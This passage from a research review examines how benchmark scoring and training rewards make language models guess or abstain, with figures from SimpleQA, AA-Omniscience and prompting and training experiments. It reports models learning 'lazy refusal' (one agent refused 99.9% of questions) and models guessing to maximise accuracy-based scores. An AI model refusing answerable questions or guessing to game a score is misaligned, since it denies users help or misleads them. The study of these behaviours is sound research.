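Davidov and colleagues prove that, if the value is known exactly, the rule does at least as well as always finishing, always abstaining or deciding from the question alone. It can still stop too early. Suppose t is 0.5 and the value is 0.4, but the next step will show whether the approach works. The value will then rise to 0.8 if it does or fall to 0 if it doesn't, with equal probability. The rule abstains and earns 0.5. Taking one more step and abstaining only if the approach fails would earn 0.65 on average. The rule misses this because the value is calculated as if the model always finishes what it starts.

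In practice the value has to be estimated. Davidov and colleagues had each model write complete solutions, marked the final answers, and trained a small neural network, called a probe, to predict the mark from the model's internal state at every token. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition-level problems, Phi-3-mini got 16% right and Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 43% when they answered everything. When the threshold was set so that the models abstained on 90% of the problems, accuracy on the problems they attempted rose to 64% for Phi-3-mini and 91% for Qwen. The best methods that decided from the question alone, or after a fixed number of tokens, reached 34% and 75%.

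Those gains came with a large loss of coverage. Out of 100 problems, the Qwen model would give about nine right answers and one wrong one, instead of 43 right and 57 wrong. This scores better only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.6 points. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems that both models already got right 87–88% of the time, abstaining on 10% of the problems raised accuracy on the rest to 92%.

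Stopping midway also saved tokens, although the model had to do some of the work first. At an abstention rate of 10%, the method saved 63–86% as many tokens as deciding whether to abstain from the question text alone, and at 90% it saved 92–95% as many. A probe trained on GSM8K performed almost as well on OlympiadBench as one trained on OlympiadBench itself, which suggests it had learned general signs of success and failure.

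The method can stop a model's work early, but it can't make the model work harder or reason better. It also uses the same credit throughout, whereas Davidov and colleagues suggest that a nearly solved question may be worth finishing even when the model is only moderately confident.

### How much work models do

Few studies have measured reasoning length or tool use under different error penalties. The closest comparison comes from Yang and colleagues, who trained search agents, which are models that look up information before answering. They added eight paraphrased copies of a false claim to the collection of Wikipedia passages, then tested the agents on questions that required several linked facts. An agent had to keep searching past the copies to find the passage with the true answer. An agent trained with accuracy grading found it 15.9% of the time, and one trained with an error penalty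 of 0.1 found it 9.4%.

Other differences between the two agents make this hard to interpret. The penalty-trained agent also earned a bonus for finding the passage, which should have encouraged searching. But it also trained on questions whose evidence the researchers had deleted, so the correct response was to abstain. A cleaner comparison started with agents already trained on examples of thorough searching. The one training run without the penalty found the passage 28.7% of the time, and the three runs with it averaged 25.8%.

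The effort model does not predict a decline from such a small penalty. For work that raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.2 to 0.7, a penalty of 0.1 increases the expected gain in score from 0.50 to 0.55. If the decline is real, it probably comes from the way models learn. *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a bias towards "lazy refusal", which arises because refusing is easier than searching in several steps. An abstention credit of only 0.05 made an agent with no earlier search training refuse 99.9% of questions.

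The bonus used by Yang and colleagues rewards work directly. It depends on the passages an agent has found and is the same whether the agent then answers or abstains, so it adds to the gain from searching without moving the correctness threshold. Its measured effect was small. Removing it made no clear difference for agents that had learned from a larger model's searches, while including it raised the share that found the passage from 20.5% to 23.5% for agents that had learned from their own model's searches.

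Mohamadi and colleagues tracked response length while training a small model on logic puzzles, with penalties for wrong answers ranging from 0 to 20. Responses averaged over 3,000 tokens at first and became shorter. But it is hard to isolate the penalty's effect on length, because a response that ran past 4,096 tokens lost points equal to half that penalty, so long reasoning became riskier as the penalty rose.

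Tsvilodub and colleagues provide more direct evidence on the role of effort. They trained four models to answer questions when they could and abstain when information was missing. When the reward depended only on correctness, average reasoning on answerable questions stayed near 1,070 tokens, and accuracy fell about 2 percentage points from its level before training. When the reward also penalized length, reasoning shrank to 275 tokens and accuracy fell about 9 points. A third reward penalized only reasoning that continued after the model first noted missing information. Reasoning then averaged 689 tokens, and accuracy fell about 3 points.

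Eighty-three participants took about 13% longer on questions that carried extra points and a larger bonus than on questions with ordinary instructions. This fits the effort model, in which multiplying the points makes more effort worthwhile. The untrained 4-billion-parameter models also reasoned for longer when they were told the task was very important, by about 160 tokens on answerable questions and 290 on unanswerable ones. But the same prompt included a request for detailed reasoning, so that request, rather than the stakes, may have caused the increase.

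## Observation: how benchmarks score uncertainty and how released models behave

Accuracy grading can encourage guessing in released models only if developers rely on tests that use it. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks to find out how common it is. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave so little that a partly false answer could score higher.

### The survey of ten benchmarks

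In mid-2025, the researchers began by examining four leaderboards, which are public tables that rank models by score. HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard combine benchmarks built by others. The other two each rank models on a single benchmark. SWE-bench tests whether models can fix faults in real software, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 expert-level questions. Without duplicates, the four leaderboards contain ten benchmarks, most of them tests of science, mathematics, reasoning or programming.

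Benchmark formats usually rule out credit for abstaining. Multiple-choice tests such as MMLU-Pro and GPQA have no "I don't know" option. SWE-bench gives a model zero whether its repair fails or it admits that it couldn't find the fault. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions such as writing a summary without commas. An abstention could conceivably pass there, but Kalai and colleagues consider this unlikely and unintended.

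WildBench is the partial exception. It uses real conversations with users, and another language model grades each response from 1 to 10. A response that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, as "I don't know" probably would. A fair response with some problems gets 5 or 6, and the rubric lists hallucinations among those problems. A model could therefore gain about two points by inventing part of an answer instead of abstaining.

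HLE also reports a calibration error, but this doesn't measure hallucination. The always-wrong model described above has no calibration error. Kalai and colleagues also describe the opposite case, a model that is always right but states 0% confidence. It has the largest possible calibration error but never hallucinates.

The ten benchmarks are not a random sample, because two of the paper's authors, both of whom have worked at OpenAI, selected them. But the scoring rules are public, and Google, OpenAI and Stanford's 2025 AI Index had all reported results on several of the ten. HELM includes tests where "I don't know" is the right answer. In one, the model has to say who probably planted a bomb after a Christian and a Muslim were seen running away. That test is on a separate safety leaderboard, so it doesn't affect the main ranking.

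### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

Kalai and colleagues also compared two released models on SimpleQA without telling them how they would be scored. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly. The later GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and left 63.2% unanswered. o4-mini was more accurate, but per 100 questions it gave fewer than five more right answers and 56 more wrong ones. GPT-5-mini would score higher if each wrong answer lost more than about 0.08 points. When the researchers stated in the question that only correct answers counted, GPT-5-mini became slightly more accurate than o4-mini, which suggests that it had withheld some answers it could have guessed.

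The table, calculated from these results, shows how much the comparison depends on the measure.

| Measure | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, as a share of all questions | 20.6% | 16.0% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 76.8% | 20.8% |
| Wrong, as a share of attempted questions | 78.9% | 56.5% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 96.7% | 24.8% |
| F-score | 20.9% | 23.4% |
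| Correct minus wrong, in points per 100 questions | −56.2 | −4.8 |

Researchers use "hallucination rate" for more than one of these. Kalai and colleagues mean wrong answers as a share of all questions, which is 20.8% for GPT-5-mini. The benchmark AA-Omniscience, described below, divides wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, which would give 24.8%. More than half of the answers GPT-5-mini gave were wrong, so both figures greatly understate the chance that a given answer is false.

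The F-score comes from Wei and colleagues, who proposed it for SimpleQA as a single number that combines accuracy with attempted accuracy. With c correct answers, i wrong ones and n questions left unanswered, it is

F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n).

Wei and colleagues warn that a model always gains by answering when it is more than 50% sure. A weak model gains by guessing even when its chance of being right is much lower. Answering instead of abstaining adds 1 to the denominator of the F-score and, if the answer is right, 2 to the numerator. Answering therefore raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above roughly half the model's current F-score, or about 12% for GPT-5-mini. Because the F-score can reward guessing, Wei and colleagues also suggested a fixed penalty for each wrong answer. With a penalty of 9, all eight models they tested would have scored below zero.

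### What the SimpleQA grader does with hedges

Qualifying words don't change the mark that SimpleQA's grader gives a complete answer, but expressing doubt does affect the mark for an incomplete one. One example in the grader's instructions asks for the names of Barack Obama's children, Malia and Sasha. "Malia" alone counts as incorrect, but naming Malia and admitting uncertainty about the other daughter counts as not attempted. Similarly, if the reference answer is 120,000 citations, "100k" is incorrect while "around 100k" is not attempted. Both earn 0 under accuracy grading. Under an error penalty of 1, "100k" would earn −1 and "around 100k" would still earn 0, although the reader learns almost the same thing from either answer.

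A model trained or selected on grades like SimpleQA's could lower its error count by giving vaguer answers, so a low error count on SimpleQA is only partly evidence that a model abstains when it should.

### AA-Omniscience and the net score

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark whose main score subtracts a point for every wrong answer. The researchers work for Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from many developers. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and the researchers used results from several companies' models to keep the set difficult. Models get no search tools. Their instructions are to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong, but this wording doesn't give the size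 of the penalty.

The score, originally called the Omniscience Index, is

100 × (correct − wrong) / all questions.

The score runs from −100 to 100 and corresponds to an error penalty of 1, or a correctness threshold of 50%. The grader also marks answers "partially correct" if they are accurate but not detailed enough, such as "25" when the reference is 24.8. These earn 0, the same as abstaining, so rounding is the best strategy for a model that has high confidence in the whole number but not the decimal.

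Anthropic's "net score", mentioned above, uses the same points. It comes from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Artificial Analysis has since adopted the name too.

At launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that abstained on every question would have come fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8 points at 36% accuracy, so it answered about 31% of all questions wrongly. Grok 4 and GPT-5 were both more accurate, at 39%, but had hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. These rates count wrong answers as a share of the questions each model did not get right. The two models answered about 39% and 49% of all questions wrongly.

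A model that often guesses can still rank first under a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer if it knows enough. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Google's model soon took first place with 13 points and beat Grok 4's accuracy by 14 percentage points. These figures imply that Gemini 3 Pro answered about 40% of all questions wrongly, a larger share than Claude 4.1 Opus did.

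By September 2026, scores on the original questions were much higher. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) lists 63% accuracy and a 51% hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra, for a score of 43. GPT-5's results give a score of about −10. With the same accuracy but GPT-5's hallucination rate, GPT-6 Astra would have scored about 33. Most of the improvement therefore came from answering more questions correctly, and a smaller part from guessing less often on the others.

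In October, Artificial Analysis released version 1.1, which dropped questions that had become too easy and corrected faulty ones. The next table combines figures from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Entries marked "about" are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Correct, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Hallucination rate, of questions not answered correctly | Net score |
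|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | about 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | about 2% | 4% | 46 |

Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon behave in nearly opposite ways but have the same net score, only because Artificial Analysis chose to subtract 1 point for each wrong answer. Per 100 questions, Fable gives 20 more correct answers than Argon and 20 more wrong ones. With no penalty, Fable would be about 20 points ahead. With a penalty of 3 points, Fable would score about 2 and Argon about 42.

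The table also shows why the denominator matters when comparing older and newer models. Fable gave wrong answers to about 22% of all questions, compared with 31% for Claude 4.1 Opus, even though the newer set no longer contains the easiest questions. Yet Fable's hallucination rate is higher, at about 69%, compared with about 49% for Claude 4.1 Opus at launch. As a model learns more, there are fewer questions it can't answer correctly, so the same number of wrong answers produces a higher rate.

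A model with very little factual knowledge can also have a low hallucination rate. At one point in 2026, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, with the lowest rate, 1%.

Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead at launch to its low hallucination rate, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro ranked first because of its accuracy. A year later, Anthropic's models had the highest accuracy and Google's had the lowest hallucination rates. Within a few releases, a developer can evidently change how readily its models guess.

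### Which leaderboards now penalize errors

Artificial Analysis also publishes an Intelligence Index, which combines nine evaluations into one ranking of models. Version 5 of the index gives AA-Omniscience 15% of the weight, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for "non-hallucination" (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It lists no separate weight for avoiding hallucinations in the other eight evaluations.

Even a 5% weight can be enough to discourage guessing on the AA-Omniscience questions themselves. If non-hallucination means 100% minus the hallucination rate, a model with Gemini 4 Carbon's results would raise its overall index by answering one more question only if its chance of being right were above about 58%. For a model with Claude Opus 5.5's results, the threshold would be about 83%, because each extra error is spread over fewer remaining questions. Under the same assumption, a model that never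 answers would get the full 5%.

The table summarises how some prominent tests and rankings treat errors.

| Test or ranking | Treatment of wrong answers and abstentions |
|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, GPQA, MATH, SWE-bench | Both earn 0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Both earn 0 in the main score; calibration error reported separately |
| SimpleQA | Three marks, though developers often quote only accuracy |
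| FACTS Leaderboard | Accuracy, with the share of unattempted questions alongside |
| AA-Omniscience | A wrong answer loses 1 point and an abstention earns 0 |
| Anthropic's net score | A wrong answer loses 1 point and an abstention earns 0 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, version 5 | 5% of the weight goes to avoiding hallucinations |

Rankings are dropping some older accuracy tests for reasons unrelated to how the tests treat uncertainty. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, because models had little room left to improve on it. Other changes do address uncertainty. Artificial Analysis says its Decision Index includes the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam with an added option to decline. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers AA-Omniscience among its tests of factuality. Penalties for errors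 have reached widely read rankings, but mainly through tests of factual recall, while Kalai and colleagues also wanted them in the main tests of reasoning and programming.

### The proposal in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*

A more detailed reform comes from Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*. It has four parts:

- Benchmarks would score correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, and publish rankings for a range of correctness thresholds.
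- Every accuracy figure would appear with the abstention rate.
- Benchmarks would identify questions on which abstaining is right, such as a request for the current time when the model has no clock or search tool.
- Models' stated confidence would receive a calibration measure such as the Brier score.

To show what the first part would change, Ravikumar rescored the eight models from the original SimpleQA paper. GPT-4o was second on accuracy, but with a penalty of 1 per wrong answer it fell to sixth, behind Claude 3 Haiku. With a penalty of 2, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku ranked first and second, although both had abstained on about 75% of the questions and answered fewer than 6% correctly. At either penalty, a program that always abstained would have beaten all eight models.

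Ravikumar accepts that a ranking topped by a program that never answers reveals little about ability, and relies on the range of thresholds to address this. A model outscores that program whenever its accuracy on the questions it attempts is above the threshold. Four of the eight models do so at a threshold of 38%, so readers could use the range to see how heavily errors must be penalized before a model stops being worth consulting. This is useful, but it only rescores one fixed set of responses. It can't show whether a model would have answered fewer questions if it had known that the penalty for errors was high, which is what an open rubric tests.

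The proposal also calls for separate abstention rates by language and population group. A model might abstain more often on medical questions in Swahili because it has less relevant knowledge in that language, or because it is more likely to decline questions of equal difficulty. Comparing accuracy on attempted questions of similar difficulty would help distinguish these explanations. Benchmarks also need reliable reference answers. Ravikumar cites an audit that found errors in about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, an older multiple-choice test. On such a question, a model that sensibly abstains scores below one that repeats the error.

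Ravikumar bases the claim that reform is necessary partly on a 2024 theorem by Bastounis and colleagues. The theorem states that a system which reasons consistently across rewordings and always answers must hallucinate infinitely often on some class of problems. Ravikumar concedes that current models don't meet the theorem's conditions. The arithmetic of expected scores supports the claim more strongly and doesn't depend on the theorem.

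### Do benchmark scores cause the guessing?

Most benchmarks measure a model after training, so unlike a training reward, they can influence its behaviour only through the people who build it. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose data, architectures and algorithms by their effect on scores, so the scores become a target in practice. This is plausible, but their paper doesn't measure how strong the influence is. Ravikumar separates the reward used in training, the scores used to choose between models, and the decisions a company makes about its product. Benchmark reform changes the scores used to choose between models, and changes the training reward only where developers also train on benchmark questions. The training experiments below test the effect of accuracy rewards directly.

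Accuracy leaderboards alone don't determine how released models behave. Wei and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o left 1% of the questions unanswered and Claude 3 Opus left 40%, although both companies faced the same public rankings. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and o1-mini had nearly equal accuracy, 8.6% and 8.1%, but abstained on 0.9% and 28.5% of the questions. OpenAI later released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini.

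Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all improved abstention through training aimed at honesty, without waiting for benchmarks to change, and Ravikumar treats this as the main objection to the reform. Ravikumar answers that such training helps when a model can detect its own uncertainty but may not help when the model is confident but wrong. This remains a conjecture. Ravikumar says an error rate below 10% on a suitable abstention benchmark, reached by training alone, would count against it.

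Gemini 4 Argon offers some evidence for the influence of scores. On the original AA-Omniscience questions, it was 5 percentage points less accurate than Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, so it would have ranked below that model on accuracy alone. But it made a large gain on the Intelligence Index, which gives weight to errors, and Artificial Analysis attributed part of that gain to fewer hallucinations. It is not known whether the ranking influenced Google's decision to release the model.

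In a 2025 article for The Conversation, *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, Wei Xing argues that user preferences are the larger obstacle, because people used to confident answers would soon leave if ChatGPT said "I don't know" to 30% of questions. Estimating uncertainty also takes extra computation, which Xing considers hard to justify in a consumer product but possibly worthwhile in critical business systems. Developers also train models on people's ratings of responses, so a preference for confident answers could influence training more directly than benchmark scores do.

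This objection points to a second cause of guessing, but the first may still apply. If both do, better benchmarks would remove only part of the pressure to guess. The 30% figure is also less alarming than it sounds. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of SimpleQA, but Wei and colleagues chose those questions because models got them wrong, and the model had no search tool during the test. In ordinary use, it would face easier questions and could look up many of the hard ones. Open rubrics also help answer the objection, because a company could give a model that adjusts to different penalties a low threshold for casual conversation and a higher one for medical advice.

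No usage figures yet settle whether a mass audience will accept a model that often abstains. Gemini 4 Carbon had one of the lowest hallucination rates on record in October 2026, but Google had opened it only to selected users.

### Limits of comparing released models

The results for o4-mini and GPT-5-mini show that a model can score higher on accuracy while making many more errors. They can't show that accuracy grading made o4-mini guess, because released models also differ in size, training data, rewards and default settings.

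Results also depend on test conditions and the choice of questions. SimpleQA prompts give no advice about abstaining, whereas AA-Omniscience prompts include an instruction to abstain when unsure, so a model's coverage on one is a poor guide to its coverage on the other. Artificial Analysis reported a hallucination rate of 15% for Gemini 4 Argon on the original AA-Omniscience questions and, a few weeks later, 4% on version 1.1.

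These scores also don't measure effort. An abstention counts the same whether the model declined at once or reasoned at length without finding an answer, and a correct guess earns as much credit as a fact the model knew. When a test doesn't provide search tools, a model that would have used them to look up the answer gets the same score as one that would have given up.

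## Prompting experiments: telling a model how it will be scored

Prompting experiments avoid some of the problems of comparing released models, because researchers can question the same model repeatedly and change only what they tell it about the scoring. A casual request to be careful may have little effect. In a 2025 preprint, Adam Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts.

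The results of two experiments that told models the stakes in numbers seem to conflict. Kalai and colleagues found that four leading models abstained more as the correctness threshold rose, while Mohamadi and colleagues found that eleven models answered nearly everything even when an error lost 100 points.

### The open-rubric experiment

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They asked each question both without a stated scoring rule and with open rubrics at thresholds of 0, 50%, 75% and 90%, equivalent to error penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. In the open rubrics, they stated how much credit an abstention would earn and told the model to abstain if its chance of being right was below the threshold. At the zero threshold, they told it never to abstain and to make a best guess.

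The researchers wanted to know which kind of test would encourage a developer to adopt a technique that reduces hallucinations. They chose a simple one:

1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model receives the question and both answers, and judges whether they are consistent.
3. If they are, the system returns the first answer. If not, it returns "I don't know".

A model that names Weghorst once and Depay once would therefore abstain. The check can't catch an error that the model makes both times.

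The table gives average points per question, first without the consistency check and then with it.

| Model | Rule unstated, L = 0 | Rule unstated, L = 1 | Rule stated, L = 0 | Rule stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
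| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

When the prompt didn't state the scoring rule, the check lowered every model's accuracy. Judging from its scores, GPT-5's correct answers fell from about 49 to 42 per 100 questions, while its wrong answers fell from about 44 to 14. A developer judged on accuracy would see only the loss of seven correct answers. When the prompt stated the rule, the check raised every model's score at all four penalties.

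The result reversed at a penalty of 0 because the researchers replaced the abstention step, which is pointless there, with one in which the model picked the better of its two answers. A developer who knew that a closed test counted only accuracy could have made the same change. The experiment shows that a system with access to the rule can guess on one test and abstain on another, so it doesn't need to sacrifice accuracy for caution. It doesn't show that stating the rule makes the check work better, because with a penalty of 1 the check already helped when the rule was unstated.

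Stating the rule also helped without the check. At a penalty of 1, it raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. The instruction to guess helped Claude Opus 4.5 most, raising its accuracy from 37% to 46%. The model had left about a third of the questions unanswered.

The same instruction to guess reversed the accuracy ranking of the two smaller OpenAI models compared earlier. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, while o4-mini's slipped from 20.6% to 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, and it gave 5.8 more correct answers and 55.9 more wrong ones per 100 questions. Only about 9% of the extra answers were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave without the instruction, so it had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have got wrong.

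### Higher penalties

With one exception, the four leading models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reprints their scores when the scoring rule was stated and there was no consistency check. The scores ranged from −0.05 for Gemini 3 Pro to −0.31 for GPT-5 at a penalty of 3, and from −1.01 for Claude Opus 4.5 to −1.50 for Gemini 3 Pro at a penalty of 9.

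These scores still reflect a large change in how the models answered once the rule was stated. GPT-5 scored −1.34 at a penalty of 9, which implies that it answered roughly 15–20% of the questions wrongly, less than half its error rate with no rule stated.

### Eleven models and penalties up to 100

Mohamadi and colleagues tested earlier models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2. They used 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K, 1,273 medical exam questions from MedQA and 448 graduate-level science questions from GPQA. Every prompt offered "I don't know" as an option. In the penalty conditions, the prompt also included a scoring rule that gave 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deducted 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer.

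The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions. On MedQA, the eleven models gave about 70,000 responses across all conditions and never abstained. Some models abstained more often on GPQA. GPT-4o's abstention rate there rose from 4.9% with no penalty to 20.8% with a penalty of 100, and DeepSeek-V3's rose from 1.6% to 10.9%.

In one example with a penalty of 5, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that a problem about two salaries was ambiguous and that "I don't know" was the safest response, but then answered 99,076.92. The grader marked this wrong, though the figure is correct if both salaries rose by 40%, which is a natural reading of the problem. Doubtful marks like this matter a great deal under heavy penalties. At a penalty of 100, a perfect model would score below zero if the reference answers to 1% of the questions were wrong.

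### Would abstaining have paid?

A low abstention rate is a mistake only if abstaining would have scored better. The next table gives the average score for answering every question, at the lowest and highest accuracies that Mohamadi and colleagues report for GPQA and GSM8K.

| Error penalty L | Correctness threshold | 24% right (GPQA, lowest) | 74% right (GPQA, highest) | 85% right (GSM8K, lowest) | 96% right (GSM8K, highest) |
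|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | −0.52 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 83% | −3.56 | −0.56 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| 25 | 96% | −18.76 | −5.76 | −2.90 | −0.04 |
| 100 | 99% | −75.76 | −25.26 | −14.15 | −3.04 |

On GSM8K, answering everything beat abstaining on everything at penalties of 1 and 5. A model that knew its exact chance of being right on each problem might have skipped a few, but near-zero abstention was a reasonable policy. The same holds for the best models on MedQA, which were wrong on 6% of questions and would have scored above zero by answering everything at any penalty below about 16. At penalties of 25 and 100, every model lost points by answering everything, so the flat abstention rates there are a failure. GPT-4o's abstention rate of 20.8% on GPQA was also far too low for a threshold of 99%.

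Mohamadi and colleagues suggest that difficulty drives abstention, since models abstained more on GPQA, where they were less accurate. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, provide evidence that low accuracy isn't enough to make models abstain. They tested ten models on GSM8K, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and the hardest part of GPQA, with penalties of up to 100. Abstention hardly changed with the penalty, even on HLE, where the models got most questions wrong.

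### Why the two experiments differ

The type of task probably explains part of the difference, though this is untested. On HLE, GPT-5-mini's scores at penalties of 10 or more imply that it gave wrong answers to over half of the questions, compared with about a fifth on SimpleQA with no rule stated. HLE is harder, but it also has many problems that a model can reason about. Reasoning usually produces a candidate answer, even if a poor one, while a question about an obscure fact may produce no clear candidate.

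Newer models may also respond better to stated stakes. The two experiments had no model in common, and Kalai and colleagues used a later generation. But the ten models that Wang and colleagues tested included Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, so recent models don't always respond. Older models were also sometimes willing to abstain. Moon describes an experiment by Kumaran and colleagues (2026) in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of items when the threshold was only 10%.

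The prompts also differed. Kalai and colleagues stated the threshold and told the model to abstain below it. Mohamadi and colleagues stated the points, left the model to work out the threshold, and asked it to "provide an answer that maximizes the expected reward". That wording may itself encourage answering. In a small additional test, Kalai and colleagues found similar performance when they stated penalties instead of abstention credits, so the wording of the points may matter less than the direct instruction to abstain.

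The graders also counted abstentions differently. Mohamadi and colleagues gave models a fixed phrase or a multiple-choice option for abstaining, whereas the SimpleQA grader also counts some hedged or incomplete responses as abstentions. Moon used that grader on smaller models and found that more than a third of the responses it counted as abstentions did not begin by stating that the model was abstaining. Some of the abstention in the open-rubric experiment could therefore be hedging. Neither experiment varied task, model generation and wording separately, so their results can't show how much each contributed.

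### Responding to the wording or to the threshold

When a model abstains more often after researchers add a scoring rule, that doesn't prove it is using the rule's threshold, because the rule also reminds it that it may decline. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), which tells models about a 9-point penalty on mechanics problems, acknowledges this difficulty and notes that testing a single threshold can't show whether abstention tracks the penalty.

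Moon separated the two effects by testing twelve versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each version answered 500 factual questions, prompted with the wording from the open-rubric experiment. In half the conditions, Moon added a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain". The table gives the average abstention rates.

| Prompt | No rule | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
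|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The added line had a large effect on abstention, while the threshold had almost none. Without the line, abstention fell as the threshold rose. With it, abstention had little room to rise above 93%, but it also barely changed in four larger or different models that started between 38% and 63%. Other changes in wording also mattered more than the threshold. At a threshold of 75%, two paraphrases of the rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%, while inviting the model to say "I don't know" without giving a threshold produced 55%.

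Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the correct option from multiple-choice questions and separately varied the penalty for wrong answers and the instruction to abstain. According to Moon, the instruction had the larger effect. But the penalties were small. A correct answer earned 4 points and a wrong one lost between 0.5 and 2, so the confidence threshold for answering ranged only from 11% to 33%.

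A model can fail to follow a threshold because it overestimates its chance of being right, or because it doesn't compare that chance with the threshold. Moon tested the second possibility by showing a model its own answer, stating the chance that the answer was correct, giving the rule and asking whether to answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the twelve versions averaged 0.04. Qwen3-14B, a larger model, reached 0.46. But when the model had to judge its own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased its abstention rate by only 3.4 percentage points.

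Wang and colleagues found a similar gap in commercial models. On HLE, GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of 51% in its answers, although with a penalty of 10 or more, answering is worthwhile only at a confidence of at least 91%. Its choices to answer or abstain matched its stated confidence on only 19% of the questions. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. Overconfidence therefore can't be the whole explanation, unless the models' stated confidence doesn't reflect how sure they are.

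### What remains of the proposal

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold, so a model that does well with open rubrics might still guess when a user asks a question without one. Conversely, a model that ignores stated thresholds might still abstain sensibly by default, as GPT-5-mini did on SimpleQA.

The evidence is strongest for the least demanding part of the proposal. To do well on a test that says it grades on accuracy, a cautious model only needs to follow an instruction to guess. GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.5 both did this, so their caution in ordinary use would no longer lower their accuracy scores. The evidence that a model can adjust its answers to a range of penalties is much weaker. The leading models did so partially on factual questions, and the small open models hardly did so at all. Open rubrics are still useful for measuring this weakness,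 and Moon recommends reporting how often a model abstains, how its abstention changes with the threshold, and which questions it answers.

A company that knows the right threshold for its product can also apply it outside the model. Wang and colleagues discarded answers whose stated confidence was too low for the penalty. On HLE, this improved the scores of all ten models at high penalties, though every score stayed below zero. Moon first asked each model whether its answer was correct, then used questions with known answers to convert the response into a more accurate probability. The share of questions answered fell from 46% at a threshold of 50% to 4% at a threshold of 90%, as it should. But the conversion didn't always work on other sets of questions. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied it to PopQA, which includes many obscure facts, the system answered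 too often and scored worse at the 75% threshold than it would have by always abstaining.

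## Training experiments: accuracy rewards compared with rewards that penalise errors

Training experiments can isolate the effect of a grading rule, which comparisons of released models can't do. Researchers can train copies of one model on the same questions, vary only the reward, and attribute any difference in how often the copies abstain to that change.

### How accuracy rewards reduce abstention

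In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. In one example, a dog owner asks how much prednisone to give at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. To get similar questions in maths and science, they took existing problems and deleted everything before the final question. They counted a response as abstaining if it expressed uncertainty or pointed out what was missing, so their measure includes some hedging.

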